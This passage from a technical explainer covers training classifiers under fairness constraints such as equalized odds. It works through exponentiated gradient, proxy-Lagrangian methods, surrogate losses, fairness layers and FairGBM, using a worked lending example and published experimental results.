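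A cap that is too low therefore makes the guarantee too weak to be useful. With the cap of 5 in the trace, the general formula allows violations of up to 20 percentage points beyond the tolerance. Raising the cap to 100 reduces this to about 1 point but makes the bound on the number of rounds 400 times as large.

Applying the classifier to new applicants adds another error, which depends on group size. For most families of classifiers, this error shrinks with the square root of the number of people used to measure each rate, so the error in Group B's TPR depends on 200 people, even though the dataset has 2,000. One term in the proof is √(ln(2/δ)/2n), the margin of error for a single rate measured on n people with confidence 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, this margin is 3.0 percentage points for the overall error, 6.1 for Group A's TPR and 9.6 for Group B's. The full bound is wider because it has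 to hold for every classifier that the learner might pick.

A sample of 200 people is thus barely large enough for a lender to set a 10-point tolerance. Agarwal and colleagues allow for this by loosening each limit according to the number of people it covers. This is statistically sound, but it gives the smallest groups the loosest limits. They also show that the algorithm's own error won't exceed the unavoidable sampling error if the cap grows with the square root of the dataset's size and ν shrinks at the same rate. The bound on the number of rounds then grows with the square of the dataset's size.

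The proof assumes that the learner finds the classifier with the lowest total penalty in every round. Common learners such as logistic regression minimize a smooth substitute for the error count, so the guarantee is only approximate for them.

### A lottery over classifiers

The final classifier is randomized. For each applicant, the lender uses U with 70% probability and W with 30% probability. An applicant whom U accepts and W rejects has a 70% chance of getting a loan, and could apply twice and get different answers. The groups' error rates meet the limits on average over the random draws.

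Randomization also guarantees that the game has a solution. A single classifier often can't be a solution, because all the classifiers in the mixture tie for the lowest penalty at the final multipliers, as U and W did earlier at a penalty weight of 0.225.

The lottery also makes the classifier's scores less informative. An applicant can get only four scores from the lender's mixture (0, 0.3, 0.7 or 1), depending on which of the two classifiers would accept. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) measured the effect on models that predict income from Alabama census data. When the study measured performance by accuracy, models trained with exponentiated gradient did better than its new method at limiting error-rate gaps between age groups. But the exponentiated gradient models did much worse when the study used the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks people.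 This matters when the scores are used for more than a yes-or-no decision. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) applies the same method in medicine, to models that predict whether patients will stay in treatment for opioid use disorder.

Agarwal and colleagues offer grid search for users who need a single fixed classifier. The trainer tries a range of multiplier values, trains one classifier for each, and keeps the one with the preferred balance of error and violation. This avoids randomizing between classifiers, but it can't reach the trade-offs that require a mixture. For the lender, grid search would find U and W and nothing between them. The lender would have to choose W to meet the tolerance, with an error of 18% instead of the mixture's 14.85%. The loss was smaller in the 2018 experiments. Grid search sometimes failed to reach the lowest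 disparities on the training data, but it came very close to the full algorithm on test data.

### The 2018 experiments

Agarwal and colleagues tested the algorithm on four datasets, training on 75% of each and testing on the rest:

| Dataset | People | Prediction | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 | Gender; in a second version, gender and race combined |
| COMPAS | 7,918 | Reoffending | Black and white defendants |
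| Law school | 20,649 | Passing the bar exam | Black and white students |
| Dutch census | 60,420 | Having a prestigious occupation | Gender |

They used logistic regression and gradient-boosted decision trees as learners and tried tolerances from 0.001 to 0.1 (0.1 to 10 percentage points). For equalized odds, they compared their method with an unconstrained classifier and Hardt and colleagues' method of adjusting a trained model. For demographic parity, they added two methods by Kamiran and Calders that change the training data, one by reweighting examples and the other by relabeling those close to the decision boundary.

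Nearly every method reduced disparity substantially with little loss of accuracy. The exception was the Dutch census data, which had the largest relative increase in error. The new algorithm matched or beat the others almost everywhere, within statistical uncertainty. Hardt and colleagues' method reduced disparities to levels indistinguishable from zero, but sometimes with a higher error than the new algorithm at an equally small disparity. Reweighting gave efficient trade-offs but often left a lot of disparity in place, and relabeling was frequently inefficient.

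Only one of the baseline methods could enforce equalized odds, so the evidence for that constraint is more limited than the list of baselines suggests. All the methods also had access to each person's group, because Hardt and colleagues' method requires it. This made the comparison fair, but the experiments did not test the algorithm without group membership as an input.

The paper presents its results as curves, but *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) gives figures from a rerun of the original algorithm with logistic regression and a cap of 20. Disparity is the average of the FPR gap and the TPR gap, and the results are averaged over ten splits of the data. On the Adult data, disparity fell from 11.2 points to 2.1, while accuracy fell from 83.6% to 82.2%. On COMPAS, disparity fell from 15.0 points to 4.6, and accuracy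 from 67.5% to 66.7%. On the German credit data, disparity fell only from 17.3 points to 15.9. A weak result is expected there because the dataset has only 1,000 people and the guarantee depends on group size.

They also ran the algorithm with a demographic parity constraint. On the Adult data, this raised the disparity in error rates from 11.2 points to 15.0, so a trainer who wants equal error rates has to constrain them directly.

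### More than two classes

The original algorithm handles only yes-or-no decisions. A school that sorts applicants into low, middle and high scorers needs a more general one, because its classifier can make six kinds of mistake. Boubekraoui and colleagues extend equalized odds by requiring that, among people who truly belong to a given class, every group has the same chance of receiving each possible label. With two groups, this requirement produces 36 limits for three classes and 100 for five.

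Their generalized algorithm keeps the same game but changes how the learner receives the penalties. Each example gets one weight per class, starting at +1 for the true class and −1 for the others, and the multipliers then shift these weights. The learner treats the class with the highest positive weight as the example's label for that round, or keeps the true label if no weight is positive. The largest absolute weight determines how much the example counts. The convergence proof still holds, with an added term for how far the learner falls short of the best classifier in each round, so it covers imperfect learners, which the 2018 proof did not.

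The table gives their results for logistic regression, using the version that enforces equalized odds. Disparity is again the average of the FPR and TPR gaps, for the class where that average is largest.

| Task (groups) | Accuracy, plain → constrained | Disparity, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Contraceptive method (religion) | 60.6% → 60.5% | 12.9 → 8.2 |
| Local crime rate (race) | 47.4% → 44.7% | 34.4 → 24.4 |
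| Drug use (race) | 68.7% → 69.2% | 21.7 → 19.1 |
| Law school admission score (gender) | 66.6% → 68.8% | 7.3 → 5.1 |
| Obesity level (age) | 66.8% → 64.8% | 31.6 → 20.9 |
| Parkinson's severity (age) | 47.3% → 47.9% | 23.9 → 16.0 |
| Wine quality (type of wine) | 45.4% → 46.4% | 12.5 → 3.4 |

Disparity fell on every dataset, and accuracy dropped noticeably only on the crime and obesity data, which have the most classes. But the remaining gaps are large, and the biggest relative improvement was on data about wines, not people. Some of this disparity may be noise. The obesity dataset, for example, has 1,490 people in five classes, so each test split has about 30 people per class, divided between two age groups. The measure can also understate disparity, because an FPR gap in one direction cancels a TPR gap in the other.

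The generalized algorithm clearly beat a multi-class method that adjusts finished predictions. The results were closer against DEMV, a multi-class method that resamples the training data. DEMV did better when the learner was a random forest, and Boubekraoui and colleagues recommend it for that case. Training the generalized algorithm took about 10 seconds on a laptop, compared with 2 for plain logistic regression.

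Retraining from scratch is harder to justify for a large neural network. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, keep a single network and train it for a fixed number of gradient steps per round. These steps minimize a weighted cross-entropy, a smooth measure of how poorly the network's predicted probabilities fit the labels. The multipliers set the weights, and a constant added to all of them keeps them positive. After the gradient steps, the algorithm multiplies each measured gap by a step size and adds the result to that gap's multiplier. It then moves the multiplier toward zero by the tolerance times the same step size, so the multiplier grows when the gap exceeds the tolerance and can shrink when the gap is smaller.

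The guarantee has the same form as the original, with an allowed excess of (1 + 2ρ)/B, where ρ measures the distance from the game's solution. Zhang and colleagues set the cap B at 10 in their experiments, so the allowed excess over the tolerance is at least 10 percentage points. With their additive updates, the bound on ρ grows with the square root of the number of limits, while the corresponding bound in the original algorithm grows only with the square root of that number's logarithm.

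They also suggest avoiding the lottery by fixing the multipliers at their average and training one last classifier. On four datasets, this classifier's accuracy was within 1 point of the mixture's, and its disparity was at most about 1 point higher. Those tests used demographic parity, so the shortcut could perform differently under equalized odds.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method with many groups and classes on three tasks they built from CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of faces. They enforced equalized odds with a tolerance of 5 points.

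| Groups and classes | Accuracy, plain → constrained | Disparity, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 groups, 4 classes | 75.8% → 75.2% | 14.6 → 5.9 |
| 4 groups, 8 classes | 63.5% → 58.5% | 43.7 → 9.1 |
| 8 groups, 16 classes | 56.3% → 48.9% | 71.4 → 34.8 |

The smallest task has 32 gaps to control and the largest has 2,048. The method almost met the tolerance on the smallest task, but on the largest it missed by 30 points and accuracy fell by more than 7 points. A companion method that adjusts the predictions of a trained network left less disparity on all three tasks. On the largest, it left a disparity of 26 points, with an accuracy of 46.4%.

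## Replacing error counts with functions that have gradients

A neural network learns by gradient descent. The training program works out how a tiny change in each parameter would change the objective, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. An error rate usually does not provide such a direction. Group B has 200 qualified applicants, so its FNR can only take values half a percentage point apart. A tiny change in the parameters shifts all 200 scores, but the FNR stays the same unless a score crosses the decision cut-off. The gradient of such a rate is therefore zero almost everywhere, as Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018) point out in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*. Where a score sits exactly on the cut-off, the rate jumps and has no gradient.

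The usual solution is a proxy, a function of the scores that stands in for the count and has a useful slope.

### The main substitutes

Suppose the classifier gives each applicant a score f and accepts everyone whose score is above zero. In the FNR, a qualified applicant counts as 1 if rejected and 0 if accepted, however far the score is from the cut-off. The common proxies replace that 0 or 1 with one of these:

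- The score f itself. The trainer averages it over each group's qualified members and limits the difference. With two groups, this is the same (apart from a constant factor) as limiting the covariance between group membership and the signed distance from the decision boundary. Bechavod and Ligett's penalties used the same quantity.
- The negative part of the score, min(0, f), which ignores how comfortably the classifier accepts people. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, use a constraint of this kind against unequal misclassification rates, which they call "disparate mistreatment".
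- The hinge, max(0, 1 − f), which is never smaller than the count and so gives an upper bound on the FNR.
- Cross-entropy, log₂(1 + e⁻ᶠ), a smooth curve that is also never below the count. FairGBM uses a cross-entropy proxy inside boosting.
- The predicted probability of a negative label, 1/(1 + eᶠ), which always lies between 0 and 1.

### How a proxy can meet its limit while the gap remains

Here are ten qualified applicants from each group, with the same FNRs as the lender's classifier. In Group A, eight people score 1 and two score −4. In Group B, six score 1 and four score −1.5.

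| Average over qualified applicants | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True FNR | 20% | 40% | 20 points, against B |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative part | −0.8 | −0.6 | 0.2, against A |
| Hinge | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy | 1.52 | 1.25 | 0.27, against A |
| Predicted probability of rejection | 41.2% | 48.8% | 7.7 points, against B |

A limit on the difference in average scores is met here even with a tolerance of zero, yet the classifier rejects qualified members of Group B twice as often as those of Group A. The hinge also gives no difference, and two of the proxies give a difference with the wrong sign. These measures all depend on distance from the cut-off, and the two people rejected in Group A are far below it. The predicted probability does best because one extreme score can't dominate it, but its difference of 7.7 points would still pass a 10-point tolerance.

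An upper bound such as the hinge is safer for a rate ceiling, because if the bound is under the ceiling, the rate must be too. But it can be too cautious. Group B's FNR of 40% would meet a ceiling of 50%, but its hinge value of 100% would not. To bound a gap safely, the trainer needs an upper bound on one group's rate and a lower bound on the other's. The matching lower bound, min(1, −f), puts Group A's FNR at −60%, so the bound on the gap is 160 points, even though a real gap cannot exceed 100.

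### "Too relaxed to be fair"

Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, show that published methods for demographic parity and equal opportunity have these problems. They find that constraining the difference between the groups' average scores does not control where the decision boundary sits, because adding the same constant to everybody's score leaves that difference unchanged. In the example above, adding 2 to every score leaves Group A's FNR at 20% and cuts Group B's to zero. The true gap is now 20 points in the opposite direction, but the proxy is still zero.

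The average-score proxy also has little effect on complex models. Lohaus and colleagues trained classifiers on 1,000 people from the Adult income data, varying both the fairness tolerance and the strength of regularization, which keeps a model simple. When regularization was weak, changing the tolerance made no difference to the true gap. A flexible model can satisfy the proxy by shifting the scores of a few selected people by a large amount, which changes few labels and barely reduces accuracy. Bechavod and Ligett may have got such good results from a similar proxy because they used logistic regression, a simple model.

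The negative-part proxy follows the true gap more closely, but it makes the constraint "convex-concave", and solvers for such problems aren't guaranteed to find the best solution. Wu and colleagues avoided that difficulty by combining an upper and a lower bound, and proved that the true gap stays within chosen limits. But on Lohaus and colleagues' illustrative data, no classifier satisfied those bounds unless the permitted gap was above 113 points, so the guarantee was useless there. Donini and colleagues gave a condition under which the average-score proxy is close to the true gap, but developers can check it only after training, when it is easier to measure the gap itself.

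### Descending on the proxy, pricing by the true rate

The proxy-Lagrangian of Cotter and colleagues starts from a simple observation about who needs a gradient. Improving the model requires the slope of each constraint with respect to the model's parameters. Adjusting the multipliers only requires knowing how far the model currently exceeds each limit, and the true rates supply that directly. So the proxy is necessary for the model and unnecessary for the multipliers, and the two players can work with different functions:

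- the model minimizes λ₀ × (training loss) + Σₖ λₖ × (proxy excess over limit k);
- the multipliers maximize Σₖ λₖ × (true excess over limit k).

The weights, including the training loss's weight λ₀, are non-negative and add up to 1. If the model breaks a limit, weight moves from the training loss to that limit. If the model satisfies every limit with room to spare, weight moves back to the training loss.

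For the twenty applicants above, the true gap keeps raising the multiplier on B's limit even though the average scores are equal. The model then has to keep raising B's scores relative to A's, even after the proxy constraint is met. With the hinge and a 50% ceiling, the multiplier falls because the true FNR of 40% is within the ceiling, even though the hinge value is 100%.

A round here is one optimizer iteration:

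1. The algorithm computes the weights from a square table with one row and one column for the training loss and for each limit.
2. The model takes a gradient step on its own function, using a small random sample of the training data.
3. The algorithm measures the true excess over each limit.
4. It multiplies the entries in the table by exponentials of those excesses, so that limits the model breaks gain weight, and rescales each column to add up to 1.

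The table is needed because the two players' objectives are no longer exactly opposed, which makes the usual solution of the game hard to compute. A weaker solution is enough if the multipliers meet a stricter standard than the "no regret" of Agarwal and colleagues' method. Under this standard, applying any rule of the form "whenever weight was on limit 1, put it on limit 2 instead" to all the past rounds would have gained almost nothing.

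The result is a randomized classifier that uses each round's model with probability proportional to that round's λ₀, so models from rounds in which the limits were badly broken get little weight. A linear program then reduces the mixture to at most one more model than there are limits, or at most nine for the lender's eight limits.

The fairness guarantee applies to the true rates on the training data and covers any limit made up of such rates, including equalized odds. The accuracy guarantee is weaker because it compares the mixture with the best model that satisfies the *proxy* limits, which may be much worse than the best model within the true limits. Both guarantees require the proxy to be an upper bound on the true excess, which rules out average scores. They also require the training loss and the proxies to be convex, so a neural network trained this way has neither guarantee.

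### Results with true rates and with proxies alone

Cotter and colleagues tested the method on the Adult data with a linear model. They required the TPR of each of four overlapping groups to be at least 95% of the overall TPR, a form of equal opportunity. The table gives the test error and each group's TPR as a percentage of the overall TPR.

| Method | Error | Women | Men | Black people | White people |
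|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.2% | 89.5% | 102% | 81.6% | 101% |
| Hinge for the model and the multipliers | 15.5% | 106% | 99% | 111% | 101% |
| Hinge for the model, true rates for the multipliers | 14.2% | 94.4% | 101% | 94.9% | 100% |

Using the hinge throughout overcorrected and raised error by 1.3 points. When the multipliers were based on true rates instead, the classifier satisfied all four limits on the training data and narrowly missed two of them on new data, with no loss of accuracy. The final mixture contained three of the 100 models saved during training.

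In the longer paper, *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, Cotter and colleagues compared twelve variants on seven tasks, four of them from Google, with less clear-cut results. On the training data, using true rates for the multipliers clearly solved the problem better. In six of the seven tasks, the simpler version of the method had a lower error than the hinge-only version and no larger violations. In the seventh, the two were almost equal.

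Cotter and colleagues call it inconclusive whether hinge-only training or training with true rates does better in practice, and their results on test data were mixed. For COMPAS, they trained a small neural network and capped each group's TPR at 5 points above the overall rate. Without constraints, the worst group exceeded the cap by 10.8 points. The best single model from hinge-only training still exceeded it by 8.0 points, while the best one trained with true rates stayed within it and had a slightly lower error (31.0% against 32.2%). But when the task was to match business listings, the hinge-only mixture missed its limits by 2.8 points and the true-rate mixture by 7.5. The hinge-only mixture was more conservative and so had a higher error, 25.4% against 20.6%.

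They still advise practitioners not to use a proxy for both players. They found little evidence that the elaborate table of weights justified its added complexity, except in one task about map searches. An ordinary gradient step on the multipliers, using true rates, usually did about as well. They also recommend keeping the best model seen during training instead of the last one, because error and violations can keep oscillating. On COMPAS, the last model from hinge-only training exceeded the limit on the training data by more than the unconstrained model did.

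### A search for the right penalty weight

Lohaus and colleagues propose a different remedy, SearchFair, which also trains on a proxy and checks the true gap. It adds a convex proxy for the gap to the training loss, multiplied by a weight λ. The proxy can be positive or negative, so raising λ keeps pushing the gap in the same direction even after it reaches zero. The classifier favors one group at λ = 0 and usually favors the other at λ = 1. SearchFair trains a model at the midpoint of this range, measures the true gap, keeps the half of the range in which the gap changes sign, and repeats. After ten repetitions, the range is about a thousandth of its original width.

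The search depends on a theorem that the true gap changes continuously with λ if the training problem is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount, and some technical conditions hold. The gap then can't go from positive to negative without passing through zero, which rules out a jump like the lender's earlier switch from U to W. Training problems for neural networks generally aren't strongly convex.

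"Too Relaxed to Be Fair" compares SearchFair with two average-score methods and Cotter and colleagues' method on six datasets, repeating each experiment ten times with a target fairness gap of zero. SearchFair's gap was very close to zero each time, and only Cotter and colleagues' method matched it. The average-score methods did reasonably well with linear models on the Adult and Dutch census data, but their gaps grew with more flexible models. On the CelebA photographs, their gaps were barely smaller than those from unconstrained training. SearchFair sometimes had a slightly higher error, and the theorem behind it doesn't guarantee accuracy.

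SearchFair guarantees demographic parity or equal opportunity up to sampling error, since in practice it measures the gap between groups on a sample. It doesn't guarantee full equalized odds, which requires closing the gaps in both false positive and false negative rates, because a search over one weight can bring only one gap to zero.

### A third player for ratios

The methods so far handle limits on sums and differences of rates. Equal precision across groups is harder to enforce, because precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) is a ratio whose denominator changes with the classifier.

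Narasimhan, Cotter and Gupta (2019), in *Optimizing Generalized Rate Metrics through Game Equilibrium*, add a third player to handle complicated formulas of the rates. This player chooses a "slack variable" ξ for each rate. The formula then applies to the ξs, and the classifier only has to keep each rate at or below its ξ. The classifier is trained on proxies for the rates, while the slack variables and multipliers are updated using the true rates.

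When the formula is convex in the rates, the final mixture comes close to satisfying the limits on the true rates. But if the trainer balances error against violations, halving the bounds on both takes 16 times as many rounds. The proof also covers the simpler version of the proxy-Lagrangian that Cotter and colleagues had recommended without a proof, again for convex training problems.

Narasimhan and colleagues offer two algorithms for ratios such as precision, which aren't convex, but neither algorithm has guarantees. One test on COMPAS required the F-measures for men and women to be within 1 point of each other. The F-measure is a score that combines precision with the TPR. One of the algorithms reduced the excess over that limit from 14 points to 4, while the overall F-measure fell from 0.652 to 0.618. Equalized odds doesn't need the third player, because it limits only differences between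 rates.

### Which pairs of losses give the right labels

The exact solution to a proxy problem can still be wrong for the original problem. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (November 2026) studies when it is right. The paper considers objectives that add a proxy for unfairness, weighted by λ, to a proxy for classification error. These proxies are called surrogate losses. A pair of them is "Fisher consistent" if, with unlimited data and no restriction on the form of the classifier, minimizing the smooth surrogate objective produces the same labels as minimizing the original one.

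For ordinary classification, a known test for convex losses depends only on their slopes at the cut-off. If both kinds of mistake carry the same penalty, the loss for a positive case must fall there exactly as steeply as the loss for a negative case rises. If wrongly rejecting someone carries three times the penalty of wrongly accepting someone, the slope for positive cases must be three times as steep as the slope for negative cases.

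With a fairness term, checking each loss separately is not enough, because the result depends on how the two interact. For example, at the cut-off, the standard logistic loss has a slope of one half and the hinge loss has a slope of 1. A trainer who uses the logistic loss for accuracy and the hinge loss for fairness therefore gives fairness about twice the intended influence over borderline cases, as if λ had doubled. The 2026 work gives necessary and sufficient conditions on the slopes and derives explicit error bounds for logistic, hinge and exponential losses. It proves that nearly minimizing the smooth objective guarantees nearly minimizing the original one if and only if the pair of losses is consistent.

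These results cover demographic parity and equal opportunity (equal TPR), whether or not the classifier uses group membership as an input. They don't cover equalized odds. They also don't guarantee any particular gap between groups, since consistency only means that the classifier is the right one for the chosen λ. A real model may be too simple to represent that classifier, and then the slopes alone aren't enough to judge the surrogate.

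### Building the limit into the network

A proxy can also be enforced as a hard rule. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* adds a final "fairness layer" to a neural network. The layer replaces the raw scores for a whole batch of people with the closest scores that satisfy the limits. Suppose two equally large groups have average scores of 0.6 and 0.2, and the limit allows a gap of at most 0.1. The layer subtracts 0.15 from every score in the first group and adds 0.15 to every score in the second. If the second group were a quarter of the size of the first, its scores would rise by 0.24 and the first group's would fall by 0.06, because moving the smaller group changes fewer scores.

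Gradients can pass through the layer, so the network trains with the correction in place. This is the layer's advantage over "projection", which makes the same correction to a network trained without it. The layer removes only the part of each gradient that would push the scores past a limit they have already reached.

The largest tests used photographs. Networks classified whether people in the CelebA collection were smiling and whether people in the FairFace collection were over 30. Their average scores had to be almost equal across demographic groups. The table gives the range of accuracy over five network designs. Every method in the table satisfied the limits.

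| Method | CelebA | FairFace |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness layer | 81.4–91.8% | 67.3–80.8% |
| Projection after training | 80.9–89.3% | 67.0–76.5% |
| Fixed penalty | 50.0–50.1% | 55.0–55.1% |

The penalty results look very poor, but the test was severe. The tolerances were 0.001 and 0.0001, and the procedure for choosing the penalty weight prioritized compliance, which led to weights so large that the networks learned almost nothing about the photographs. The comparison also left out adjustable multipliers, so it doesn't show how the layer would perform against the proxy-Lagrangian. The layer's gain over projection is better evidence, and it appeared in all ten comparisons.

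On the loan data, where tuning the penalty had failed, the layer's advantage over projection was small. The layer improved the area under the ROC curve by 1.5% on average, while a very large penalty cut it by about 45%. On 32 artificial prediction problems, the layer had the lowest test loss in 22 to 27, depending on batch size. It did worse than the other methods in six to eight problems with tight limits when the batches were large. Penalties often failed to meet the limits in these problems, even though the researchers had chosen the weights on separate validation data.

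The layer guarantees a limit on the difference in average scores between groups within each sufficiently large batch. For small batches, a multiplier carried over from one batch to the next keeps the average gap within the tolerance in the long run. Neither version limits the difference in error rates after a cut-off turns scores into decisions. The layer also needs each person's group as an input when it makes a prediction.

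A version called "expected equalized odds" limits the difference between groups in average scores among people with the same true outcome. None of the classification tests used it, and a lender would have trouble applying it to new applicants, because running the layer would require the lender to know in advance who was going to repay. Even with that knowledge, it would not change the scores of the twenty qualified applicants in the earlier example, because their average score is already zero in both groups. The FNRs would stay at 20% and 40%.

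## Enforcing the limits inside boosting

Boosting remains a strong competitor to neural networks on tabular data, such as loan applications and bank records, and it runs on modest hardware. It builds one classifier out of many weak learners, each of which only has to do a little better than guessing. The weak learners are usually small decision trees. Each tree returns a number based on the answers to a few yes-or-no questions about an applicant, and the classifier adds up these numbers. Each round of boosting adds one tree and leaves the earlier trees unchanged, so the new tree has to make up for their errors. A trainer can therefore enforce limits on error rates by changing how much each mistake counts when the next tree is trained.

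### How FairGBM prices mistakes

Gradient boosting trains each new tree to predict a target for every person. If the current model gives a qualified applicant a 30% chance of repaying, the target is +0.7, because the right answer is 100%. An unqualified applicant with the same 30% has a target of −0.3. The model then adds a fraction of the tree's output to each person's score. The targets are the negative gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the scores, so adding each tree is a step of gradient descent on the scores.

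FairGBM, which Cruz and colleagues built on Microsoft's LightGBM library, puts the fairness limits into those targets. It follows the simpler version of the proxy-Lagrangian, with smooth proxies for the trees and true error rates for the multipliers. Each round has four steps:

1. The algorithm computes everyone's target from the loss plus, for each limit, the multiplier times the proxy violation.
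2. It measures the current model's true error rates in each group, at a decision cut-off of 50%.
3. It fits a tree to the targets and adds the tree to the model.
4. It changes each multiplier by the true excess over the limit times a step size, and resets any negative multiplier to zero.

In the lender's case, put a multiplier of 0.05 on the FNR gap, average the loss over all 2,000 applicants, and average each group's proxy over its qualified members. The targets for qualified members of Group B then grow by half, and those for qualified members of Group A shrink by a fifth. A qualified applicant with a 30% predicted chance of repaying has a target of about 1.05 in Group B and 0.56 in Group A, instead of 0.7 in both. (These figures ignore a constant that FairGBM adds to the scores inside the proxy.)

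By default, Cruz and colleagues' software limits the FPR and FNR gaps with a tolerance of 1 percentage point each and uses a multiplier step size of 0.1. At those settings, the lender's FNR gap of 20 points would add 0.019 to the multiplier per round. If the gap stayed the same, the multiplier would pass 0.25 after 14 rounds, and the trees would start lowering the scores of Group A's qualified members. The right step size therefore depends on how quickly the trees can close the gap, and the documentation strongly recommends tuning this setting.

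In theory, the finished classifier is randomized. For each applicant, it draws a round at random and uses only the trees up to that round. This takes no extra memory because each stage of the model contains all the earlier ones, whereas exponentiated gradient may have to store 50 separate models. Cruz and colleagues found that using all the trees for every applicant gave similar results. This version also gives each applicant a fixed answer, but the theoretical guarantee does not cover it. They also argue that boosting meets the convexity condition that neural networks fail. That claim seems too strong, since a proxy for a gap subtracts one convex function from another, and the difference may not be convex.

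### An objection to the proxy

Shilova, Sakho and colleagues (2026) object in *OT-FairBoost* that FairGBM enforces a relaxation of the error rates instead of the rates themselves. They are partly right, because FairGBM fits its trees using a proxy, although its multipliers follow the true rates. When the proxy and the true rates rank the groups differently, a limit can stop affecting the trees. FairGBM compares every group with the group whose proxy is highest. Among the twenty qualified applicants in the earlier example, the cross-entropy proxy is higher in Group A, although the true FNR is higher in Group B. The true gap raises the multiplier on the limit that compares Group A with the worst-off group. But because Group A has the highest proxy, it is compared with itself, so the proxy violation is zero and has no slope. The multiplier keeps rising without affecting the trees until the ordinary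 loss raises Group A's two extreme scores enough to reverse the order of the proxies.

Shilova and colleagues instead penalize the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the groups' whole distributions of predictions. For two groups of equal size, this is the average squared difference between predictions after sorting each group's predictions and pairing them by rank. The penalty's gradient for each person is proportional to the difference between their prediction and the one it is paired with, so each new tree pulls the two closer together. People in the same leaf of a tree get identical predictions, which makes their ranking ambiguous, and much of the method's mathematics deals with such ties.

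For equalized odds, the trainer compares the groups separately among qualified and unqualified people. In the twenty-applicant example, the four rejected members of Group B pair with two accepted and two rejected members of Group A, so the penalty is positive even though the groups' average scores are equal. If the score distributions matched exactly, the error rates would be equal at every cut-off, which is more than equalized odds requires. Shilova and colleagues report better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness than competing methods, but the trainer has to tune their penalty's fixed weight.

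### Census incomes and bank fraud

Cruz and colleagues first tested FairGBM on an income task and a fraud task, and the conference version of their paper added four more census tasks. The income task used 2018 census data on 1.6 million US working adults to predict who earned more than $50,000, with the FNRs of men and women constrained to be equal. The fraud task used more than 500,000 online applications for accounts at a large European bank, about 1% of them fraudulent. A positive label means suspected fraud, so a false positive is an honest applicant whom the bank refuses. The bank wanted an overall FPR of 5%, and the fairness constraint required equal FPRs across age groups. Cruz and colleagues trained models on four months of applications, chose among them using the fifth month and tested them on the sixth.

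FairGBM enforces its fairness limits at a decision cut-off of 50%. They may not hold if a bank moves the cut-off after training, as it ordinarily could to reach an FPR of 5%. Cruz and colleagues therefore added an overall FPR ceiling of 5% as another constraint. During training, this constraint's multiplier shifts the scores until the 50% cut-off gives roughly the required FPR.

The fairness score in these tests is a ratio. For the fraud task, *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization* (Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the smallest group FPR divided by the largest, so 100% means equal rates. The lender's FPRs of 5% and 10% would score 50%. With two equally large age groups and an overall FPR of 5%, a score of 87.5% means FPRs of about 4.7% and 5.3%.

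The table gives test results from the first version of the FairGBM paper. Each method was used to train 100 models, and each row shows the one with the best weighted sum of performance (75%) and fairness (25%) on separate validation data. The hours are the total for all 100 models.

| Method | Income: accuracy | Income: fairness | Income: hours | Fraud: share caught | Fraud: fairness | Fraud: hours |
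|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, no constraint | 80.7% | 77.4% | 4.6 | 59.5% | 77.4% | 1.4 |
| FairGBM | 81.7% | 99.7% | 9.9 | 66.1% | 87.6% | 3.5 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 81.9% | 93.9% | 99.4 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Grid search | 82.0% | 67.6% | 43.8 | 28.4% | 99.9% | 21.4 |
| Random search over multipliers | 81.2% | 79.3% | 37.1 | 38.9% | 88.9% | 10.3 |

On the income task, FairGBM came closest to equal FNRs, lost almost no accuracy, and took a tenth of the time exponentiated gradient took. On the fraud task, in the conference version of the paper, FairGBM caught 65.9% of fraud at a fairness score of 87.5%, while grid search caught 23.7% at 98.4%. Out of 10,000 applications, 100 of them fraudulent, FairGBM would stop about 66 of the frauds and grid search about 24. At an FPR of 5%, both would turn away about 495 honest applicants. Grid search spreads those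 refusals more evenly between age groups, but few banks would give up most of their fraud detection to change each group's FPR by well under a percentage point.

FairGBM appears to catch more fraud than unconstrained LightGBM because the selection rule excluded the LightGBM models that caught the most fraud, which were very unfair. When Cruz and colleagues put 95% of the weight on performance, the chosen LightGBM model caught 67.2% of fraud at a fairness score of 35.7%, which for two groups of equal size would mean FPRs of about 2.6% and 7.4%. FairGBM's result did not change, so the constraint reduced the fraud caught by about 1 percentage point.

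FairGBM was also compared with weaker methods on fraud than on income, because Cruz and colleagues left out exponentiated gradient. That method returns only yes-or-no answers, so it has no cut-off that can be adjusted to reach an FPR of 5%. A simpler method had already done fairly well on the same bank's data. In 2021, Cruz and colleagues trained ordinary models with many different settings and searched for those that did well on both fairness and fraud detection. One version of the search caught 64.0% of fraud at a fairness score of 74.2%, while the same type of search without regard to fairness caught 68.4% at a score of 35.2%. The fairer models would have approved, on average, 411 more accounts a month for honest older applicants. A bank could therefore get much of the improvement without any constraint in training, although FairGBM did better on both measures.

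### A test of full equalized odds

The income task equalizes only FNR and the fraud task only FPR. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023), co-written by FairGBM's lead author, later tested FairGBM with FNR and FPR equalized together. The study trained 1,000 models on each of five census tasks, using 50 random settings for each of 20 combinations of learner and fairness method. Each task had between 0.6 and 2.3 million people and four racial groups. The study measured violations of equalized odds by the largest gap in FPR or TPR between any two groups.

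FairGBM and exponentiated gradient gave the best trade-offs among the methods that act before or during training. Cruz and Hardt also tried a simpler approach. They took the model with the most accurate underlying scores, disregarding fairness, and chose a separate decision cut-off for each group. At every level of violation, this one model matched or beat all 1,000 trained models.

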